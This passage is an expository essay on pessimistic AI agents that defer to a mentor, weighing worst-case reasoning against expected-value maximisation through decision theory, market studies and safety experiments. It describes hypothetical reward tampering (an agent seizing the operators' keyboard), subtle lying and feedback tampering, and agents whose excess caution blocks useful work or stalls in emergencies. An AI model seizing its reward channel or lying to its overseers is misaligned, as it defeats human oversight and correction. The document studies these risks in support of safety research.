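This criticism rests on the assumption that more reward is better. In Cohen and Hutter's Oxford example, reward may depend on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys somebody presses. If it depends on the keys, the agent with the higher reward could be the one that has seized the keyboard.

An expected-value maximiser may act on the keyboard model even if it thinks that model is unlikely. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.7 per step in both models, while taking over the keyboard earns 1 in the keyboard model and 0.1 in the satisfaction model. The agent could try taking over the keyboard for one step and return to work if that failed. At a discount factor of 0.99, the trial would lose 0.006 if the satisfaction model were true and gain 0.3 if the keyboard model were, so it is worthwhile once the keyboard model's probability reaches about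 2 per cent. A pessimist with both models in its set values the trial at its worst case, 0.694, and so prefers ordinary work at 0.7. With $\beta = 0.95$, it keeps this preference as long as the satisfaction model has a probability above 5 per cent.

Cohen and Hutter note that an agent might need control over all existing infrastructure to keep its reward secure. Cohen's intuition is that preventing such behaviour would take much less pessimism than the safety theorem requires for an event like "everyone is probably about to be dead". He expects the mentor's demonstrations to make all the leading world-models roughly accurate about normal actions, so that the agent has something safe to fall back on.

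The argument works only if the set includes a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. It also gives the agent no reason to refuse the factory scheme, where higher output may be exactly what the designers want. And the agent stays cautious even in an emergency. As one reader of Cohen's summary remarked, extreme circumstances cannot move such a conservative agent to extreme action.

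### An average is only as good as its prior

An expected-value maximiser has the highest expected value under its own prior, but it may do very badly in the actual world. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI using what they call a dogmatic prior.

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and a small number $\varepsilon$. The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but pays nothing forever once it does anything else. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, this world fits the evidence exactly as well as the normal one, so its probability stays at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$. Departing from $\pi$ can pay only if the threat is false, so its expected value is at most

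$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent is 91 per cent sure that any departure leads to hell. It will therefore stick to any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.1, and never find out that departing does not lead to hell.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct answer. A dogmatic prior can make it get only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right. Similar priors can trap it in a loop or on one arm of a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Such priors are artificial, and the threat does not affect an agent that looks only one step ahead. But Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, and that no useful standard remains by which it is optimal regardless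 of the prior.

This weakens the charge that a pessimist "falls behind", because an expected-value maximiser can fall behind a coin-tosser. But it does not show that pessimism solves the problem, because with the same prior and no mentor to ask, Cohen and Hutter's agent would be stuck too. The hellish world would be in its set at any $\beta$.

With a mentor available, the agent would still draw the normal world about 9 per cent of the time, and could then defer if the mentor seemed likely to earn more. The mentor would refute the threat as soon as it did something other than follow $\pi$ and received a reward. A comment in the online discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a similar solution for AIXI, a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices. Cohen writes that his agent, even with no pessimism, would have a performance guarantee that AIXI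 lacks. Mentee and the Golden Handcuffs agent both maximise an average, and they also have guarantees of matching a mentor.

### Where the two rules nearly coincide

How much expected value a pessimist gives up depends on how much its world-models disagree. Suppose the models in its set differ by at most $\delta$ about the value of every plan it is considering. Each plan's worst case is then at most $\delta$ below its average over the set, so choosing the best worst case gives up at most $\delta$ of that average. Models outside the set have a total probability below $1-\beta$, and they can add at most that much to the loss. By the agent's own beliefs, the total loss is therefore less than

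$$\delta + (1-\beta).$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.95$, this is 0.06.

Cohen and Hutter's Lemma 3 shows that the leading models come to make the same predictions about the results of what the agent actually does, including its deferrals. If the mentor ran the new scheme often enough, $\nu_2$ would become improbable and the pessimist would value the scheme at 0.95, just as an expected-value maximiser would. The objection is therefore weak for familiar courses of action, but it still applies to plans that nobody has demonstrated, which may offer some of the largest gains.

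### Changing plans and avoiding information

Decision theorists have a more basic objection to worst-case choice, which is that it can make an agent work against itself. The standard theory is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility. The chooser has a set $C$ of probability distributions and picks the option $f$ with the highest worst-case expected utility:

$$\max_f \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)].$$

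Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the chooser does not need a posterior to select the set. According to the essay *Ambiguity by Design*, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1989 that such a chooser satisfies all the standard axioms of rational choice except the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, an event in which two options give the same result should not affect which one is better.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how people violate it. Thirty of the urn's 90 balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 1.

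| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who follows the maxmin rule prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The second choice differs from the first only in that yellow also wins under both bets. No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely.

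This becomes a practical problem when information arrives in stages. Suppose yellow wins in any case, and the person has to choose between adding red and adding black. They first plan to add black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Then they learn that the ball is not yellow. If they update every distribution in their set, red now has a chance between 1/3 and 1, and black a chance between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so they abandon the plan and choose red.

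If they can foresee this, they have a reason to avoid free information. If they hear whether the ball is yellow, they will end up with "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3 of the prize in the worst case. Committing to black without hearing it is worth 2/3, so they would pay up to a third of the prize not to be told. An expected-value maximiser never has such a reason, because it can always ignore free information and do as well as before.

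Cohen and Hutter's agent showed a version of the first fault when it planned a bet and kept postponing it. Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, study an investor who weighs the best case as well as the worst, and whose preferences are also inconsistent over time. They look for strategies that the investor would still want to follow later, given what her future selves will do. Condie and Ganguli (2012), in *Pricing effects of ambiguous private information*, find a milder effect than paying to avoid information. In their market model, cautious traders react to extreme private news but ignore moderate private news, so prices never come to reflect the moderate news.

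### Do cautious investors survive?

Markets offer a way to study the claim about competition. Economists say that an investor survives if their share of consumption does not shrink to zero in the long run. Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, asked whether investors who follow the maxmin rule survive alongside expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs. Expected utility is the average of how much an investor values each outcome, so expected-utility maximisers may still dislike risk.

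Maxmin investors mostly do not survive in markets. Beker's *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* gives the two conditions under which they do. The true distribution must lie in the interior of the set of distributions they consider, and they must be completely insured, so that their consumption does not depend on what happens. The second condition fails if the economy as a whole has good and bad years, because not everybody can then insure fully. Even where maxmin investors survive, they have no lasting effect on prices.

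Guerdijkova and Sciubba (2012) explain the mechanism in *Survival with Ambiguity*. An investor who plans for the worst case behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with wrong beliefs, and in a complete market wrong beliefs are costly. Suppose good years have a probability of 0.6, but an investor acts as if it were 0.5. If everyone is equally patient and has logarithmic utility, the ratio of this investor's consumption to that of a rival with correct beliefs typically falls by about 2 per cent a year. After 100 years the ratio is about 13 per cent of its starting value, and after 500 years it is about 1/24,000 of that value.

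Guerdijkova and Sciubba see two weaknesses in Condie's comparison. First, only the expected-utility maximisers know the true distribution, so the maxmin investors may lose because of ignorance rather than caution. Second, the maxmin rule is the most extreme form of caution, so the comparison leaves open how milder forms would do.

They therefore gave both kinds of investor the same correct beliefs and the same patience, and used a smoother form of caution that never relies on the worst distribution alone. Cautious investors survived with positive probability and kept influencing prices if their aversion to unknown odds grew as they became poorer. Their caution led them to save more, especially when they had little, and this made up for their distorted beliefs. If their aversion stayed constant or grew with wealth, they tended to vanish. These differences arose only when the economy had good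 and bad years and investors could never learn the odds. If they could learn the odds, the cautious investors survived and came to behave like everyone else.

The evidence therefore supports the charge against extreme pessimism in a market with well-informed rivals. It applies less to an agent like Cohen and Hutter's, which may have no rivals and whose main concern is losses that no later saving can repair. Surviving in these models also means only keeping some consumption, not doing well by a designer's standards.

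### When every model is wrong

The expected-utility maximisers in Condie's comparison already had correct beliefs. *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) considers markets in which no trader's list of models includes the true one. A Bayesian trader then tends to favour whichever model has fitted best so far, even if a blend of several would predict better.

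For example, suppose a coin is fair but a trader's only models give heads a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. A long enough run of heads makes a Bayesian trader nearly certain of 0.7, and a later run of tails can make it nearly certain of 0.3. A trader who updates only part of the way each time keeps more weight on both models, so its estimate stays closer to 0.5. Bottazzi and colleagues prove that such an underreacting trader is, in the long run, at least as accurate as the best single model. In earlier work that they cite, a trader of this kind sometimes drove a Bayesian out of the market. The advantage partly disappears when the true process is more general than the traders' models allow, for instance when each result depends on the one before. None of these traders plans for the worst case, so the study doesn't show that pessimism would fix this weakness in Bayesian learning.

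*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) shows that an expected-utility maximiser who trusts a list of wrong models can earn less in the long run than a safe option guarantees. In the factory, suppose the routine earns 0.6, and the scheme earns 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. One of the agent's models gives the scheme a 95 per cent chance of working at each step and the other gives it 70 per cent, but the true chance is 30 per cent. However much evidence the agent sees, it will never value the scheme below 0.7, so it will use the scheme forever and earn, on average, half of what the routine would have earned.

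A worst-case agent with the same two models would make the same mistake, because the scheme's worst case is also 0.7. Taking a minimum over a list gives no protection against what is missing from the list. Lanzani's agent therefore also considers probabilities that none of its models predicts. It values an option under a model $q$ as

$$\min_p\left(\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \frac{1}{\lambda}R(p\,\|\,q)\right),$$

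where $R$ is the KL divergence, and then averages these values over its models. The second term makes a pessimistic alternative count for less the further it departs from the model, and a larger $\lambda$ weakens that restraint. If a model gives an option a 90 per cent chance of earning 1 and otherwise 0, the option is worth nearly 0.9 when $\lambda$ is close to zero, 0.84 when it is 1, and 0.23 when it is 10.

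Lanzani lets $\lambda$ rise when the agent's models fit the evidence badly and fall when they fit well. He proves that one way of adjusting it guarantees the safe payoff in the long run even if every model is wrong. If one of the models is right, this adjustment adds no loss beyond the ordinary risk of learning too little about untried options. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) provides a general decision theory for people who regard all their models as approximations.

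In Lanzani's setting, each action affects only the present payoff, so his agent can find out by experience that its models are wrong without lasting harm, unlike an agent that wrecks its only machine. But his result shows that an agent does not have to choose permanently between maximising expected value and planning for the worst case.

### An infra-Bayesian learner

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, is another attempt to handle worlds that an agent's models fail to describe. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the uncertainties it can assign probabilities to and takes the worst case over the rest. It uses a different update rule, designed to prevent the changes of plan that occur under the maxmin rule.

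When ordinary Bayesian updating rules out a possibility, it discards whatever the agent's plan would have earned there. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps that amount as an offset. In Ellsberg's urn, after hearing that the ball is not yellow, it still counts the prize it would have won on yellow. Betting on black as well still has a worst case of 2/3, while betting on red as well has a worst case of 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan and no longer has a reason to avoid the information.

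In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems. They checked that it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when it had probabilities for everything. They then gave it a bandit with two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step. The first arm's chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

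Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent, which chooses the second arm, with agents that were certain of one pair of chances, some of which chose the first. In the worst case, always choosing the first arm loses 0.5 per step compared with the better arm, while always choosing the second loses 0.3. But as the researchers acknowledge, an expected-value maximiser that considered all the allowed pairs equally likely would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if the first arm keeps giving more reward. That makes sense if an adversary might be luring it into switching, but otherwise it wastes reward.

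Their last experiment tests what happens when the agent's prior is wrong. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world these are the only rewards, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of $-1{,}000$. The reported losses are consistent with a 1 per cent chance of this at each pull, over runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky but used ordinary probabilities for the arms. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a prior probability of 99 or 1 per cent. Some maximised expected value at each pull, and others used Thompson sampling.

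| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4 per cent | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Expected value | 99 per cent | 4 per cent | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Expected value | 1 per cent | 65 per cent | 609.6 |
| 99 per cent | Thompson sampling | 99 per cent | 7.5 per cent | 28.8 |
| 99 per cent | Thompson sampling | 1 per cent | 64.5 per cent | 595.2 |
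| 1 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1 per cent | Expected value | 1 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 0.4 |
| 1 per cent | Thompson sampling | 1 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as an expected-value maximiser with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made it do very badly. Its median regret there was 39.6 out of a possible 40, which means it typically chose the worse arm 99% of the time.

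A prior of 1 per cent on risky worlds when the truth is 99 per cent is an extreme error, and a much smaller correction would have been enough. In a risky world, the higher-reward arm is worth $0.7 - 10 = -9.3$ per pull on average. An agent that gives risky worlds a probability $\alpha$ values that arm at $0.7 - 10\alpha$, which is below the other arm's 0.3 once $\alpha$ exceeds 4 per cent. An expected-value maximiser with a prior of 10 per cent would have started out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, in both safe and risky worlds. This fits Armstrong's argument, since a modest change to the weights in the average would have given the same protection. But the designer would have to know that 1 per cent is too low, which the infra-Bayesian agent did not require.

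The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next. Its agents also had no mentor to ask. A mentor who knew the world was safe could have pulled the better arm for them, but making the risky hypothesis 20 times less likely relative to the safe one would have taken about 300 uneventful pulls.

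## What caution costs in practice and how to reduce it

With a mentor, a cautious agent should avoid much of the loss that the infra-Bayesian agent had in safe worlds. But the agent may still take up a lot of the mentor's time, reject good things because they are new, and do too little in an emergency.

### An agent that keeps asking

In Cohen and Hutter's online summary, Cohen says he is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. Rohin Shah takes this to mean that the agent might always defer, and so be useless. He compares pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world too much. Because both methods ignore what people value, he doubts that either can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

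"Always" is too strong if Corollary 7 holds, since the chance of deferring then falls to zero. But the corollary gives no date, and a rough calculation suggests how long the wait could be. As at timestep 1,024 in the earlier example, the mentor has to choose at step $n$ whenever the agent's set contains the twin for "it is now step $n$". A standard code writes the number $n$ in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2(n+1)$ bits. Suppose the twin needs only these extra bits and the true world-model keeps a posterior probability of 0.5. The mentor must then choose every action for which

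$$n\log_2^2(n+1) < \frac{0.5}{1-\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Actions the mentor must choose first | Time needed at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 23 | 4 minutes |
| 0.9999999 | 23,700 | 66 hours |
| 0.9999999999 | 9.3 million | 3 years without a break |

A real programming language would add some overhead, and five more bits would cut the 23,700 to about 1,400. But the calculation uses no facts about the factory. The mentor has to do this work even in a harmless world, because every early moment is new. Letting the mentor choose the first $N$ actions, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, would cover the same steps and save no work.

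The mentor must also stay on call afterwards, because the requests may never end. If the agent asks for help only once a month, the mentor has to understand a situation that the agent has spent the month creating. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, the upper bound on safety deferrals also grows in proportion to $L$.

### Records and emergencies

Neither agent can tell good new events from bad ones, and the good ones are often easier to describe. Suppose the factory's mentors have never made more than 1,000 parts in a day. A program can recognise a new record with a single comparison, but it would need far more code to recognise that everyone is probably about to die. Any setting of $\beta$ or $L$ strict enough to guarantee against that disaster is therefore also strict enough to block the record.

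Cohen and Hutter's agent would stop at 1,000 parts. It could go further only by occasionally deferring to the mentor, who might then make the next part. The agent would get stuck again at higher records until it had enough precedents for breaking them. People who want superhuman results from the agent would therefore need a mentor to lead it past many of the simplest milestones.

In an emergency, the agent can defer to the mentor, but it may not do so reliably. Suppose a fire breaks out and the routine's value falls to 0.1. Flooding the room with foam would be worth 0.9, but nobody has ever done it, so its twin gives it a value of 0. The agent carries on with the routine unless it defers. If all its hypotheses assign a value of 0.9 to following the mentor, it defers when the noise $Z$ is below 0.8, which has a probability of 40 per cent. The mentor then takes one action, so if the rescue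 needs five mentor actions in a row, the chance of completing it without interruption is $0.4^5$, or about 1 per cent.

If the routine were worth 0 in some world-model in the set, the zero condition would hold and the mentor would keep control. The agent therefore handles a hopeless situation better than one that is serious but not hopeless. The Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to the mentor at once if the fire is novel enough. But if fires are familiar and the best plan is still worth 0.1, its safety trigger does not activate, because 0.1 is well above $-1$.

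### Is there a safe and useful middle setting?

Armstrong doubts that designers can find a suitable level of pessimism, $\beta$. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* (2020) compares pessimistic agents with quantilisers, which choose at random from some top fraction of their options instead of taking the best. The extremes are easy to predict for both. A quantiliser with a tiny fraction behaves like a maximiser, and one that includes every option behaves randomly. A pessimistic agent also behaves much like a maximiser when $\beta$ is near 0, and it is totally conservative when $\beta$ is near 1.

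The problem is with intermediate values of $\beta$. In one possible world, results might collapse once $\beta$ falls below some value, while in another the agent might be useful only well below that value. No single setting would suit both. The designers cannot find the safe range by plotting results against $\beta$, because they cannot fully define the results they want. Armstrong thinks $\beta$ is even harder to interpret than a quantiliser's fraction.

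The factory example supports him. With a setting of 0.95, the agent is cautious before the favourable sensor reading and bold after it, although the reading does not change whether the scheme wrecks the machine.

But Armstrong considers the parameter for an agent without a mentor. At $\beta = 0.98$, the agent keeps to the routine even after the reading, but a mentor who knows that the scheme is safe can demonstrate it. Too much caution then delays the scheme's benefits rather than losing them for good. If the mentor knows no more than the agent, Armstrong's objection still applies.

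Designers could also let the agent try several values of $\beta$ and keep the one that earns the most reward. This is reasonable in a computer game, where a bad value loses a few games, but it makes little sense where a value that is too low could cause the disaster $\beta$ is meant to prevent.

### Experiments on pessimistic learners

Gaskett's 2003 finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good came from experiments with Heger's worst-case algorithm. According to García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, he tested it in a world with a cliff where actions had partly random results. The algorithm keeps the lowest estimate it has ever made of an action's return, so one bad outcome can permanently lower its estimate of an action that nearly always works. In Gaskett's test, the agent did not reach its goal.

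He then tried a compromise. The learner estimates the value of an action as

$$r + \gamma\big((1-b)\max_{a'}Q(a') + b\min_{a'}Q(a')\big),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $Q(a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ next. It plans as if, at each later step, it will take the worst action with probability $b$. Setting $b$ to 0 gives ordinary learning and setting it to 1 gives the worst case. At $b = 0.5$, the learner was about as pessimistic as Heger's, although it sometimes reached the goal.

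Compounding may explain why $b = 0.5$, the middle of the scale, produced such extreme behaviour. Suppose the path runs beside the cliff for ten steps, and the worst action at each step is to walk off. With $b = 0.5$, the learner plans as if its chance of getting past were $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. With $b = 0.05$, it plans as if the chance were $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent.

Worst-case training can also fail by leaving the learner nothing to learn from. In one experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the learner controlled a mouse that had to find cheese, and an adversary chose the levels on which the learner would earn the least. Training failed, and the researchers suspect that the adversary mostly chose levels where the learner never received any reward. The mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the adversary's levels,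 compared with about 18 per cent normally. On an impossible level every policy earns 0, so the learner has no basis for choosing between policies. The same problem arises under Cohen and Hutter's zero condition, but their agent can then defer to a mentor.

Milder pessimism has done better. Van Wolfswinkel (2024), in *Acting in the Face of Uncertainty*, trained models of a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout on 5 million frames of recorded play. When a program planned with such a model, it subtracted a penalty from each predicted reward to allow for the model's uncertainty. He compared three ways of setting the penalty:

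- by how rarely the recordings contained the same move in the same state;
- by how much five separately trained networks disagreed;
- by how much one network's predictions varied when random parts of it were switched off, a technique called dropout.

He trained three models for each method and ran each evaluation 100 times. The five networks performed best, clearly beating a planner with no penalty. Counting helped to varying degrees, but dropout generally did not help. Some of the five networks' advantage may come from averaging out their errors rather than from pessimism.

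The counting method also used the actual game to identify the states that each plan would reach, which a real agent could not do. The method would be useless for Cohen and Hutter's agent, whose states never repeat. Every move would have a count of zero and so receive the same penalty, which would not change the agent's choice.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, applied pessimism to language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use it to select or train better answers. The reward model can overrate strange answers that the human comparisons do not cover. Xu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to minimise

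$$\big(\text{score of the answers it ranks highest} - \text{score of reference answers}\big) + \kappa\cdot\text{prediction error},$$

where the prediction error measures how badly the model explains the human comparisons. A larger $\kappa$ makes the model less pessimistic, the reverse of Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$.

The second term makes the pessimism strongest where evidence is scarce. Suppose people compared one style of summary with a reference 100 times and preferred it 90 times. The score difference that fits best is $\ln 9$, or 2.20. With $\kappa = 1$, fine-tuning lowers it only to 2.09, because a lower value would fit the 100 choices poorly. If another style won its only comparison, fine-tuning can lower its score to the reference's level with little loss of fit, and a program that picks the highest score is then no longer pushed toward that style.

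On a standard set of summarisation tasks, the method raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. It also worked without the usual KL penalty, which Xu and colleagues argue penalises some policies too little and others too much. Their proof covers only policies that the data represent well, so it offers little assurance about unprecedented behaviour.

None of these learners could ask for help. The deferral experiments in earlier sections tested other designs. Only one of those designs was pessimistic, and it was pessimistic about its mentor rather than the world.

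| Experiment | What the learner was pessimistic about | Result | Could it ask for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskett's cliff | Chance events | Extreme caution did more harm than good | No |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Which level it would face | Training failed | No |
| Van Wolfswinkel | Errors in its model of the game | Five networks helped, dropout mostly did not | No |
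| Xu and colleagues | Errors in a reward model | Win rate rose from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent | No |
| Mentee's grid | Nothing | Beat its mentor, deferring on 6.7 per cent of steps | Yes |
| The restaurant imitator | What its mentor would do | No client quit, with about 487 requests per run | Yes |

Researchers have also developed practical algorithms for learning to defer to human experts. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that these algorithms compare the learned success rates of the AI and the expert, and that recent work extends them to sequences of decisions. Success rates are a good guide when new cases resemble old ones. If an AI reads 95 per cent of X-rays correctly and a doctor 90 per cent, the AI should usually keep the case. But the comparison is little help with the first image from a new kind of scanner, where a pessimistic agent would be most likely to ask the doctor.

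### An adversary that looks for bad world-models

*Safety cases for Pessimism* turns Cohen's early suggestion of an adversary into a training method:

1. The agent acts in the real world and records what happens.
2. An adversary learns a world-model from the record. Its prediction error may exceed the best model's only by a set amount, but within that limit it makes the agent's rewards as low as it can.
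3. The agent trains in the adversary's world, then returns to the real one.

The permitted extra error, or leeway, replaces $\beta$. If the error is the total logarithmic loss plus a suitable penalty for complexity, it ranks world-models just as the posterior does. In the factory example, $\nu_2$ is then $\ln(0.90/0.07) = 2.55$ nats worse than $\nu_1$, so a leeway of 2 nats excludes $\nu_2$, while 3 nats lets the adversary use it.

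Cohen's main example is lying. Suppose every lie in the training data earned the lowest reward. This could mean that people punish all lies, or that they punish only the lies they recognise. Even if the second explanation is more likely, the adversary can choose the first. The agent can then try subtle lies that nobody has told before and find that they also earn the lowest reward. Cohen expects the same method to discourage tampering with the feedback.

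The result depends on how designers measure the leeway. Suppose a mentor safely opened a valve once in a million recorded steps. A model that gave the safe outcome a 1 in 20,000 chance has about 10 nats of extra loss. If designers limit the total loss, that is probably enough to exclude the model. But the average extra loss is only 0.00001 nats per step. If designers limit the average, the adversary can still choose this model, and the agent may never learn that opening the valve is safe.

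A search may also miss the worst model. The agent then overestimates its pessimistic value and is less cautious than the designers intended. If the search is too effective, it may find a world where nothing earns any reward, as in the mouse game.

Training on regret could help with this last problem. The adversary would look for worlds where the agent does much worse than it could have, so it would gain nothing from an impossible level, where no policy does better. In Cohen and Hutter's setting, the agent could be compared with the mentor. A world that ends all reward at step 1,024 whatever anyone does would then no longer stop the agent, but a world that punishes an action the mentor avoids still would. Their theorems concern the lowest value, though, so this version would need its own proofs.

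### Being pessimistic about fewer things

Cohen also suggests making an agent pessimistic about only selected questions. It could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary probabilities for whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

This could avoid a lot of needless caution, because small doubts add up. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent things, each with a 95 per cent chance of going well, and each combination of outcomes is a separate world-model. With $\beta = 0.95$, an agent that is pessimistic about everything has to consider each of the ten going wrong on its own, and 22 of the 45 possible pairs going wrong together. If only one of the ten could cause a disaster, a selective agent could assume the worst about that one and average over the other nine.

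The drawback is that someone has to choose the questions, and therefore list the dangers. Cohen and Hutter's original agent did not need such a list. Selective pessimism suits dangers that people can name and illustrate with data, such as lying, but it gives no extra protection against dangers they have not thought of.

Cohen also suggests making misleadingly reassuring models more complicated, so that the agent needs less pessimism overall. He illustrates this with a puzzle called eliciting latent knowledge, in which an AI guards a diamond and its designers train a reporting program on camera footage labelled by people. One program that fits the labels reports whether the AI's own model implies that the diamond is there. Another reports what a person watching the footage would think, so a thief who fools the camera would also fool this program. Cohen would train several programs that fit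 the labels and raise the alarm if any of them reported a theft.

Suppose the misleading program, which imitates human judgement, is 10 bits simpler than the accurate one. The adversary then needs a leeway of 6.9 nats to reach the accurate program, but that leeway also admits superstitions that add up to 10 bits to the simplest model. If a better training method made the misleading program 8 bits more complex, a leeway of 1.4 nats would be enough and would exclude most of those superstitions, but finding such a method is difficult.

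### More demonstrations and more mentors

Demonstrations are the most direct way to correct an agent's unfounded caution about familiar actions. Suppose a world-model with a prior probability of 0.01 predicts that each use of the routine has some chance of ending all reward, while the true model, with a prior of 0.99, predicts no such risk. The table shows roughly how many uneventful demonstrations it takes to remove the false model from the agent's set at a discount factor of 0.99.

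| Chance of ruin per use | Share of the routine's value left in the false model | Demonstrations at $\beta = 0.999$ | Demonstrations at $\beta = 0.9999999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8 per cent | 22 | 110 |
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 230 | 1,150 |
| 0.1 per cent | 91 per cent | 2,300 | 11,500 |

Making $1-\beta$ ten thousand times smaller takes only about five times as many demonstrations, and the agent's longest-lasting fears are the ones that matter least. High pessimism is therefore fairly practical for routine work. But no number of routine demonstrations removes the twin for an action nobody has tried, so the mentor has to try that action too.

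Several mentors can try more things than one can. In the Golden Handcuffs design, an event has a precedent as soon as any mentor has caused it. But each mentor also adds risk. If ten mentors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 1 per cent.

The agent also learns about each mentor more slowly when there are more of them. The leading term in Ebtekar and Cohen's performance bound is divided by the square of the chance that the agent picks a given mentor. With the earlier settings but ten equally likely mentors instead of one, the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls rises from about 284 million times $T^{2/3}$ to about 28 billion times $T^{2/3}$.

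The algorithm lets any mentor take over when the safety trigger fires, and the proofs hold whichever one does. Designers could therefore reserve the most careful mentor for those moments and let bolder ones act only in the random stretches meant for learning. But random stretches can begin at any time, including at a dangerous moment, so the bold mentors would still have to be trustworthy.

### When caution is not a graceful failure

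Cohen argues that an agent hampered too much by pessimism fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is true in the factory. An agent that sticks to the routine when the scheme is safe loses 0.35 per step, but the designers can stop that loss by letting it try the scheme later, whereas they can't undo the wrecking of a machine.

Holding back is less safe when the world is already heading for trouble. In Armstrong's example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Pressing it might start a launch or cancel one. A reader of his post adds that an agent may have its greatest impact by failing to change something within its power, and cites Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not let people come to harm through inaction.

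Cohen and Hutter's agent may handle the button better if it is more pessimistic. Suppose it assigns 97 per cent probability to a world where the button starts a launch, so that pressing is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.6. In the other world, the button cancels a launch already under way, and the values are reversed. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first world. It waits and never asks the mentor, because no mentor-model is worth more than 0.6. With $\beta = 0.98$, it considers both worlds, finds that every policy has a worst-case value of 0, and calls the mentor. An expected-value maximiser without a mentor would wait, accepting a 3 per cent chance of disaster.

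This helps only if the mentor answers before the launch and knows what the button does. A pessimistic learner with no one to ask, like those in most of the experiments, would still have to choose. Delay can also do harm without a sudden crisis. If people are suffering from a problem the agent could solve, they keep suffering while it waits for a precedent.

Whether the failure stays graceful also depends on how the designers respond when the agent seems useless. They can add demonstrations or accept the delay, but they may instead lower $\beta$ until the agent does something impressive, and so choose its value for usefulness rather than safety. The agent's behavior may also change without warning, as it does in the factory example once $\beta$ drops below 0.90.
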